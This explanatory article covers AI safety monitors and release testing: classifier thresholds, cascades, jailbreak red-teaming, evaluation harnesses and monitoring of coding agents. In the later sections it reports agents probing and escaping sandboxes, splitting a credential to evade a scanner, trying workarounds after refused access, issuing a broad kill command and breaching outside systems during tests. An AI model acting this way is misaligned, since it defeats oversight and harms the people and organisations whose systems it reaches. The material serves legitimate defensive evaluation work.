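Researchers often train and test monitors on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained monitors for Anthropic on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, but assumed that harmful prompts make up a negligible share of live traffic. In the earlier example with 500 harmful and 500 harmless cases, 99% of the monitor's alarms were real. If the monitor had the same error rates on the live traffic they assumed, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real.

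Small test sets also can't measure the low false positive rates that matter. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.05% would most likely raise no false alarms on 500 harmless cases. Even if a monitor raised none on 5,000, its true rate could still be about 0.06%.

AUROC, the usual summary score, has a similar weakness. It averages a monitor's performance over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 0.1% gets only a thousandth of the weight. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead used a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. Their measure is much better suited to deployment, but even a false positive rate of 0.1%, the lowest it covers, would produce 10,000 false alarms a day in the assumed product.

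### Two rules for choosing a threshold

Kramár and colleagues, who built the Gemini probes, chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted average of error rates on their validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about security 2. With one dataset of each kind, the average would be

(50 × FPR_ordinary + 5 × FNR + 2 × FPR_security) / 57

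where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate.

The weights reflect a judgement about how many false alarms are worth tolerating to catch an attack. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. On the assumed traffic, 100,000 false alarms count as much as ten missed attacks, so catching one more attack justifies up to 10,000 false alarms. If attacks were ten times as common, the same weights would justify only 1,000. A team that copies the weights will therefore get a different trade-off if attacks are more or less common in its own product.

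The rule also gives all missed attacks the same weight, whether they would deface a website or shut down a hospital. It gives a security engineer's harmless question a weight of 2, a twenty-fifth of the weight of an ordinary request. The rolling-window probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of short ordinary requests but 6.71% of short harmless security questions. According to their overview of the datasets, the validation data contained no harmless security questions, so their weight affected the published test error but not the threshold.

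Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They raised it to 5 because the miss rates were "extremely high".

| Rolling-window probe | Missed attacks weighted 5 | Missed attacks weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary requests | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| False alarms on short security questions | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 9.96% |
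| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |

If all the assumed traffic consisted of short requests, a weight of 1 instead of 5 would avoid 49,000 false alarms a day and miss eight more attacks, or about 6,000 fewer false alarms for each additional missed attack. No test result can establish whether catching one more attack justifies that many false alarms. The threshold may not explain the whole difference, because the weights also determined which of 100 training runs the researchers kept.

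Limits on false alarms are an alternative to weights. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used them for an Anthropic system with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than the unguarded model on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs
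- at most 5% false positives on single-message conversations from WildChat
- at most 5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a collection that includes many harmless requests that look harmful.

A product manager can work out how many users such a limit would block, since 0.5% of 10 million exchanges is 50,000. But the team can't tell from the limit how many attacks the monitor would miss. With a slightly looser limit, the monitor might catch many more, and the team would have to test several limits to find out.

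A limit's reliability also depends on the data the team uses to check it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set two later Anthropic systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On live traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The error was harmless here, but the same method could produce more refusals than planned on another product's traffic.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

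Running a second language model on every exchange is expensive. A cascade reduces the cost by running a cheap monitor on everything and an expensive one only on the cases that the cheap one passes on. If c₁ is the cheap monitor's cost per exchange, c₂ the expensive one's, and f the share passed on, the average cost is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

In one of Anthropic's cascades, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the expensive classifier costs 1 per exchange, the cascade costs

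0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433

The cheap classifier accounts for about 77% of the total cost (0.333 of 0.433) because it runs on everything. Halving its price would reduce the total to 0.267, while halving the price of the expensive classifier would reduce it only to 0.383.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which takes almost no compute. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so total compute fell from 0.433 to about 0.055, which matches the roughly eightfold saving they report.

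A cascade can tolerate many false alarms from its first, low-compute monitor because each one leads only to another check. In the assumed product, passing on 10% of exchanges would send a million a day to the second classifier, which uses more compute, but users would see a refusal only if that classifier also flagged the exchange. The extra delay would affect only the exchanges that received the second check.

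A cascade misses any harmful exchange that the first classifier doesn't flag, because the second classifier, which uses more compute, never receives it. If the first flags 95% of harmful cases and the second catches 90% of the harmful cases it receives, the cascade catches only 85.5%. Anthropic's researchers set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

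On fixed test data, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some cascades did slightly better than the expensive classifier alone, because the cheap monitor removed some of that classifier's false alarms. The best cascades also cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. The cost figures are illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential. The researchers warn that the cheap monitor may be easier for attackers to deceive than the expensive one, but this experiment did not test that.

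In Anthropic's later design, the probe also influences the final decision. For exchanges that the probe sends to the classifier, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination caught more attacks than either monitor alone, probably because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds. The probe accepts inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and passes the rest to a language model. This saves money on both low-scoring and high-scoring inputs, but unlike in Anthropic's design, the language model cannot correct the probe's confident false alarms.

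The selected probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Passing more cases to Flash than the best setting required increased the error. At every level of cost, the probe worked better with Flash than with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the researchers left the cost of Pro's reasoning out of the comparison.

The evidence for the cascade's advantage is weaker than these results suggest. The 95% confidence intervals of most settings overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about the apparent ranking. Much of the uncertainty comes from the probe, because another 100 training runs could have produced a different best probe. The researchers also varied the thresholds and plotted the results on test data, which may favour the cascade, though they don't consider this a problem. The share of inputs that the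 best setting sends to Flash is also unclear, because the paper gives both 8% and about 3%. A team estimating its own costs would have to measure that share on its own traffic.

### Anthropic's classifiers from prototype to product

The prototype that Anthropic described in 2025 would have made a poor product because it refused too much traffic. Sharma and colleagues trained it to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using examples that language models generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They set the thresholds to stop as many attacks as possible, and the prototype refused about 44% of traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. In the assumed product, that would be 4.4 million refused exchanges a day.

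To reduce refusals, the researchers added many more kinds of harmless content to the constitution, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. To save compute, they used a smaller model for the classifiers. With these changes, a system covering the same weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. A version covering only chemical weapons refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than an unguarded model and used 23.7% more compute, so some of the improvement came from covering fewer weapons.

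The 0.38-point increase was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations and corresponds to about 19 extra refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, reports that the increase was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on questions about chemistry.

The system that Anthropic presented in January 2026 flagged 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts its extra compute at roughly 1% if applied to traffic from the model Claude Opus 4.0. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs, including their own implementation of the previous generation:

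| System | Compute (previous generation = 100) | Live traffic refused or flagged | Attack queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
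| January 2026 system: probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the single classifier, an intermediate design that used 50% more compute than the previous generation. Compared with the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Dividing the earlier 23.7% by 29 gives about 0.8%, reasonably close to Anthropic's estimate of 1%.

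Anthropic also describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, for chemical weapons only, in a small sample, while the 0.05% is the share of a month's traffic that a broader system flagged. The drop from the previous generation's 0.073%, measured on live traffic, is just under a third. The cascade of two classifiers refused less traffic than the final system, so Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals to make monitoring much cheaper.

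### What shadow deployment measures

The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic ran the system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026.

Where harm is very rare, a shadow deployment gives a good estimate of false alarms even if nobody labels the data. In the assumed product, a flag rate of 0.05% means 5,000 alarms a day. At most 100 of them can be real, so at least 4,900 are false. The team can also use the recording to check whether it has enough computers for the busiest hour. If the probe passes on 5.5% of exchanges, the expensive classifier has to handle 550,000 a day.

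A shadow deployment can't count harmful exchanges that the monitor misses and nobody has labelled. Suppose two monitors each raise 5,000 false alarms a day, but one catches 90 of that day's 100 harmful exchanges and the other catches none. They would flag 0.0509% and 0.05% of traffic, a difference that normal daily variation could easily hide. A team that compared only flag rates could choose the monitor that catches nothing.

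A monitor that never intervenes also gives users no refusals to complain about and attackers no reason to change their methods, so flag rates may change once it starts blocking. Human reviewers can check a sample of the alarms, but the team also needs known harmful cases to estimate how many the monitor misses.

### What the attack tests add

Anthropic obtained such cases by red-teaming, or asking people to attack the system. Testers looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, and especially for universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject. In a two-month test of the prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak.

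That result came from a system that refused 44% of traffic. Sharma and colleagues tested the usable version, which covered chemical weapons, only with automated attacks. It blocked about 95% of them, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. Anthropic then ran a week-long public demonstration on chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four of them got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one with a universal jailbreak. A team that loosens a monitor's thresholds to make it usable should therefore repeat the attack tests at the new thresholds.

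Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the January 2026 system and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The researchers define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The rate was 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation.

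One vulnerability is too few to prove an improvement. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in their rewards, half of their questions and the model that the classifiers protected. Results also depend on the testers' skill. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

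Faults in the surrounding software can also make a good monitor ineffective. One apparent universal jailbreak of the prototype succeeded because the system kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier raised an alarm. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

The low vulnerability rate is Anthropic's own measurement. The company developed the classifiers, ran the tests and decided what counted as a success. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues thank the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but give no separate results from them.

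## Turning a research evaluation harness into a release test

A release test is an evaluation that a new version of a product must pass before it goes to users. Teams rarely have to write one from scratch, because researchers publish harnesses together with their tasks. But researchers usually build these harnesses to compare models, so a team has to replace much of the harness before it can use the results to predict how its own product will behave.

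Suppose an online shop wants to release a language model agent that answers customers' questions, looks up orders and can refund up to €50 without asking anyone. The shop wants to know how often the agent would pay a refund that the shop's rules forbid.

### The parts of a harness

*Inspect* is an open-source harness with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, develops it with Meridian Labs. One example is a security exercise in which a model has to find hidden text, the "flag", on a Linux machine. The dataset holds the puzzles. The solver, Inspect's name for the scaffold, is a simple agent that can run commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. The agent may submit up to three answers and has to stop after 30 messages. The scorer checks whether an answer contains the flag, and Inspect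 records the run in a log.

| Part | Name in Inspect | What the shop can reuse | What the shop must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | Dataset | Published trick requests that suit many products | Conversations about its own orders and rules, including refunds that the agent should pay |
| Scaffold | Solver | A simple published agent, for comparison only | Its own agent, with the prompts, tools and permissions of the release |
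| Test environment | Sandbox, setup steps and limits | The software that creates the sandbox | Copies of its order and payment systems, with invented customers |
| Scorer | Scorer | Simple checks, such as whether a text contains a given string | Its refund rules, written as code where possible |
| Log | Log | The format and the viewer | The version numbers of its prompts, tools and documents |

Inspect makes these replacements fairly easy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks* calls for evaluations that let users replace the dataset, solver and scorer without editing the original code. It is harder to know which of the remaining settings suit the product.

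In the flag exercise, the agent may try again after a wrong answer. A model that succeeds half the time on each independent attempt would score 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% with three attempts. The shop's agent gets no signal that it has just paid a forbidden refund, and so no second attempt, so the shop's test should allow only one. The limit of 30 messages could hide failures that occur only in long conversations. Unless the team names another model, Inspect's standard model-based graders use the model under test to grade its own answers.

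Forgotten settings can also change the result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks*, a page of the Inspect documentation, lists four sources for a setting: the evaluation itself, code that adapts it, environment variables and the command line. Each overrides the ones before it. Inspect also looks for a settings file in the current folder and, if it finds none, in the folders above. If an engineer saved a temperature (the setting that controls how much the model's answers vary) in that file months ago, it could change the release test without anyone noticing. The shop can export the settings a run used from its log and compare them with the product's.

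### A score belongs to a model and a scaffold together

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their main business and tested 14 combinations of six models and four commercial agent products. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but 53.45 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. The comparison doesn't show which difference between the two products caused the gap. One possible explanation is that Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model, and has had more opportunity to fit them to each other. Whatever the cause, a company needs to test the model inside the same agent software it will ship.

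Guo and colleagues divide a scaffold's work into six jobs, which helps explain how it can matter so much. The scaffold determines what the model observes, which parts of the history it sees, how the loop of steps runs, what actions are possible, what the system stores, and how it checks the work. If the shop's scaffold drops old messages to save money, the agent may forget that it has already refunded an order, and a test in a scaffold that keeps every message would miss this problem.

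The shop should therefore put its own agent into the harness. Meridian Labs' extensions let a user run Claude Code this way by naming it as the solver, and Meridian Labs' *Claude Code* lists options for adding to the agent's system prompt or forbidding particular tools. For other agents, the UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Bridge* describes a relay program that runs inside the sandbox. The product's agent sends its requests to the relay instead of to the model supplier, and Inspect passes them to the model under test.

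Even then, the bridge's default settings can change the product:

- The bridge ignores the agent's own temperature, reply length and reasoning effort, and uses the evaluation's settings instead. An option reverses this.
- Many agents use a second, smaller model for background work. The bridge sends those requests to the main model unless the team maps the smaller model's name. If the shop uses a small model to summarise long conversations, the test would use the larger one and could miss a summary that leaves out an earlier refund.
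- The bridge withholds web search unless the evaluation allows it. Inspect logs a warning when this happens, because the transcript would otherwise look as if the model had chosen not to search.
- The bridge drops most of the technical headers that an agent sends with its requests, including those that switch on a supplier's experimental features. A product that depends on such a feature would run without it.

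These defaults make sense for research, where the tester wants control over the model and its network access. For a release test, the shop has to review each one.

### When the scorer is wrong

The shop's scorer could read the final list of payments and fail any run that contains a forbidden refund. Even a scorer that looks this simple could contain errors. Two OpenAI audits found many errors in scorers that experts had already reviewed.

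The first audit was of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model receives a real bug report and the faulty code, and hidden tests are used to check its repair. Three engineers had checked every task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

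Most of the faults were of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which did not appear in the task description, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the task description. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three bugs.

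About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the set, are faulty. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the gap between that score and 100% could therefore have come from the tests rather than the models.

OpenAI also checked whether answers had leaked into the models' training data. Every model it examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which suggests that these were in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task did not mention, and correctly linked it to a later version of the software. A model can therefore pass an overly strict test because the answer was in its training data. The shop can reduce this risk by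 writing its own cases and keeping them private.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which leaves roughly 70% sound. The best models passed 80.3%, so they must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the set, although some of their solutions to those tasks may have been correct.

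The most harmful flaw in a release test is a test that accepts incomplete work, because it lets a bad product through. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks and the agents in only 4.1%, so a team should not rely on a model alone to find such tests. The earlier audit was unlikely to find them because it looked only at tasks that o3 often failed.

### How to check a scorer

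The shop can look for both kinds of error before it relies on the scorer:

1. It runs a reference solution, which the scorer has to pass. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes tasks that can include one for this purpose. This check would not have caught the `get_annotation` fault, because the reference solution used that name.
2. Someone who has not seen the reference writes another correct solution. The scorer has to pass that too.
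3. The team submits wrong solutions, including an empty one. In one, the agent refuses a refund politely and pays it anyway. In another, it avoids the €50 limit by paying €40 twice. The scorer has to fail them all.
4. Several people judge a sample of passed and failed runs from the shop's rules, before they see the scorer's verdicts. OpenAI's engineers worked in a similar order on SWE-Bench Pro and passed disagreements on for further review.
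5. After correcting the scorer, the team applies it to the stored logs. Inspect can do this without running the model again, but the log has to contain what the new scorer needs, such as the final list of payments.

If a model does the grading, the third and fourth checks also show roughly how many forbidden refunds the grader misses. The shop will need that estimate to interpret a perfect result.

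### What 300 runs without a failure prove

Suppose the agent completes 300 test conversations and pays no forbidden refund. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The shop can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same limit. At that limit, a million conversations would include about 9,900 forbidden refunds, which could cost nearly €500,000 at €50 each. The true number may be far smaller, or even zero, but the shop can't tell from this test.

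| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 29,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes 300 independent runs. If the shop writes only 30 conversations and runs each ten times, the repetitions show whether the agent is consistent but add little information about situations outside those 30. In the worst case, where each conversation either always fails or never does, the test has only 30 independent results and the limit is about 9.5%.

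Grader errors also raise the upper limit that the test can put on the failure rate. A grader that detects only half of the forbidden refunds is as likely to record no failures in 300 runs at a true failure rate of 2% as a perfect grader is at 1%.

Repeating the test until it succeeds invalidates the guarantee. A product that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the developer tests up to ten such versions and releases the first to pass, there is about a 40% chance that one will be released. The developer should decide before testing how many runs to make and how many failures to accept, and should count every attempt, including those that failed.

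The limit also applies only to conversations like those in the test. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) ran agents on 20 tasks, such as booking flights and handling orders, then reworded the tasks and added irrelevant details and corrections. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% (from 155 to 141 of 160 runs). The study is small and its models are old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current products. The method is still useful, because real customers also change their minds halfway through a request. The study also made tools time out or return incomplete data. The shop could do the same with its copy of the payment system, because an agent that receives no confirmation might pay twice.

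### What teams do in practice

Few product teams seem to test this way. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025, and bases its main results on 86 agents in production or pilot use. It found that 74% of deployed agents depend mainly on human evaluation. Three quarters of teams used no formal benchmark and relied instead on expert feedback or A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. The participants came largely from the researchers' own networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly from the Americas, so the paper does not present these percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry.

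Human evaluation can suit the products in that study. More than 90% served people rather than other software, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. When an expert reads each draft before using it, many errors never reach anyone else, but the shop's agent pays refunds without such a check. If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, 300 conversations take 25 hours and 3,000 take 250 hours. Human review alone would be an expensive way to show that fewer than one conversation in a thousand fails.

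Lu and colleagues also surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Seventeen had little confidence that they could tell whether a model update improved their product, seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task.

Teams that collect evaluation results can't always use them. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly models from outside suppliers. The interviewees could see that an answer was wrong but not whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused it, so they didn't know what to change. The sample is too small to show how common this problem is.

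A harness with separate parts can help find the cause of a failure. Suppose the shop's agent refunds a sale item, which the rules forbid. Perhaps the prompt doesn't mention sale items, the search failed to find the rule, or the model didn't follow it. The shop can run the same conversation 100 times unchanged, then 100 times with the correct rule inserted by hand. If failures fall from 20 to 2, the search is probably the cause. If they stay at 20, the shop should look at the prompt or try another model. This works only if the log records which documents the agent received.

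Van der Maden and colleagues see informal "vibe checks", in which people try a product and judge whether its answers seem right, as a necessary response to unpredictable models, and they want to help teams build on these checks. Vibe checks can reveal a fault nobody had thought to measure, but the shop would still need a formal test to put an upper bound on how often it occurs.

### Failures that the tests missed

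Companies with much larger testing programmes also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and the company suspended access to it.

In one case, the model was working on a public programming contest. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up in the same situation. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two pieces and reassembled it later, so the scanner never processed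 it whole.

A short test would probably have missed the first failure. A test that judged each action separately might have missed the second, because each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, which a test limited to 30 messages could miss.

OpenAI then wrote new evaluations based on these failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish. To test the new safeguards, it reconstructed and reran a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

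This is useful evidence that real failures can improve a test, but OpenAI gives no counts and made the severity judgements itself. It also acknowledges that a replay might not reproduce the misbehaviour, because the model's behaviour varies and the reconstruction is imperfect, so one clean replay is weak evidence of a fix. If the original failure occurred in one run out of ten, a replay would have a 90% chance of looking clean even without a fix, and a team would need 29 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 10%.

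One of the low-severity cases shows why the scorer has to examine attempts as well as outcomes. The model issued a command that would have stopped every program it was allowed to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. A scorer that checked only the machine's final state would have recorded a success.

The shop can turn its own incidents into tests in the same way. It would save the state of the order system as it was before the incident, remove personal data, run the case many times and add variations with other products and amounts. It should withhold some of these cases from the developers. Otherwise they may tune the prompt to fit these cases, and the test will no longer show how the agent handles new ones.

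### Keeping the test away from the real world

A release test can itself cause harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. A configuration error in a harness can let a model act on real systems while the testers believe it is in a simulation.

A sandbox alone doesn't prevent this. According to the institute's guide to the bridge, the model's supplier runs some tools, such as web search, on its own computers. An agent that calls one of them reaches the network even if the sandbox blocks all outgoing traffic, so the bridge withholds these tools by default. Inspect also has a simpler bridge that runs the agent outside the sandbox, with access to the tester's network and files. The institute warns against using it with models that may act adversarially.

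For the shop, an obvious danger is connecting a test agent to the real payment system. The test copy should have its own credentials, which the real system rejects, so that one wrong address in a settings file can't move money. Before each test, an engineer can check from inside the sandbox that the real payment system and the open internet are out of reach. During the test, any attempt to contact an outside address should stop the run and alert someone, since the contest case suggests that a model may keep trying to get out of the sandbox.

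### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Isolating a test can make it easier for the model to recognise. A shop doesn't look real if its customers all have names like "Test User 12" and its payment system has no history. If the model notices and follows the rules more carefully than it would with real customers, the measured failure rate will be too low.

In the SWE-bench Verified audit, GPT-5.2 was working on the task with the unmentioned parameter when it wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model was taking the tests into account, but this was a programming task, so the example doesn't show that a model would act more safely because it recognised a safety test.

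OpenAI's long-running model behaved worse in use than earlier tests had suggested, but OpenAI attributes this to longer tasks and greater persistence, not to the model recognising tests. The model also misbehaved in the contest case, which was an evaluation. Together, these observations show that models sometimes recognise tests, but not how much this changes safety test results.

A team can measure the effect on its own product by writing two versions of each case, one with obvious signs of a test and one based on real conversations with personal data removed, and comparing the failure rates. It can also search the model's reasoning for mentions of being tested, although a model may detect a test without this appearing in its reasoning. The shop would need about 2,300 runs of each version, nearly eight times as many as in its original test, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference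 between failure rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

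## Running a monitor in service

Suppose the online shop releases its agent and adds a monitor that recognises nearly every forbidden refund. The shop could still lose money for reasons that have nothing to do with the detector:

- The shop connects the monitor to its website but forgets that the same agent also answers emails.
- The monitor checks conversations overnight, after the money has gone.
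- An alarm arrives on Saturday, and nobody reads it until Monday.
- The employee who reads it has no authority to switch off the agent and can't reach anyone who does.
- The shop has deleted the conversation, so it can't find out what went wrong or test a repair.

A monitor in service needs a connection to every relevant workload, a limit on its delay, people to review its alarms, authority to stop the system, and records. In 2026, OpenAI had trouble with several of these when it monitored its own agents.

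### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI's employees use coding agents that can reach some internal systems, including the code behind the company's safeguards. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the monitor that OpenAI had run on these agents for five months by March. The monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, to read the whole conversation, including the tool calls, their results and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down while it works). It gives each suspicious case a category and a severity and sends the case to people for review.

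The monitor covered more than 99.9% of this coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local setups. The monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes after it ended, so it could not prevent anything the agent did during the session. If an agent deleted a file at the start of a ten-hour session, the review might come ten and a half hours later.

Over the five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, fewer than one per 10,000 sessions. Many of these came from employees who were deliberately testing it. No real session triggered the highest severity level. The alerts were still useful. In one case, a system refused an agent access, and the agent tried several workarounds before complying. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this, and rewriting them made such cases rarer but did not eliminate them.

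### What the figures leave open about missed cases

According to Tarre, the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports, which OpenAI has not given. If there were ten, catching them all would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor misses at most 26% of such cases. With 100 reports, the limit would be 3%. Either limit would apply only to misbehaviour that employees notice. An agent that hid its actions well could escape both the employees and the monitor, and this comparison would not reveal it.

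OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the monitor's false negative rate on real traffic. The monitor caught every case in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several ways.

Critics also object to using a model to monitor a similar one, because if the agent started to scheme against the company, a monitor built on the same model might choose not to report it. One of the monitor's developers at OpenAI accepts that collusion is a concern and wants to measure it, but for now favours the most powerful models as monitors. One reason is that the main fault OpenAI sees in its agents is an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it, and a monitor with that fault would presumably try hard to find misbehaviour. The developer also says that OpenAI checks every session several times with different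 monitors, including older models.

This reasonably addresses the fear of deliberate collusion, at least while the agents show no sign of long-term plans. It addresses shared blind spots less well, because older models from the same company may overlook the same things. OpenAI could measure the overlap by planting known cases and counting those that every monitor misses.

The monitor's reliance on written reasoning may also become a problem. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Some changes that improve models also strengthen these abilities. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

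### Monitors that were not running

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Some agents got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to their test tasks. The breach took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it with the breach the next day. By then, Hugging Face had announced that someone had broken in.

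OpenAI already had monitors designed to detect this kind of behaviour, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident" (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

OpenAI's technical report gives part of the reason. The company had left off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products because the evaluation was meant to measure the models' full abilities. Its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on coding agents rather than research workloads. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs because it considered them the riskiest.

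Evaluators who want to measure agents' full ability have a good reason to switch off a classifier that blocks requests, but that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only records and alerts, since the agents could have attempted the same tasks while it ran. The evaluation combined capable agents, tools and reduced safeguards, so it arguably needed monitoring more than ordinary coding did.

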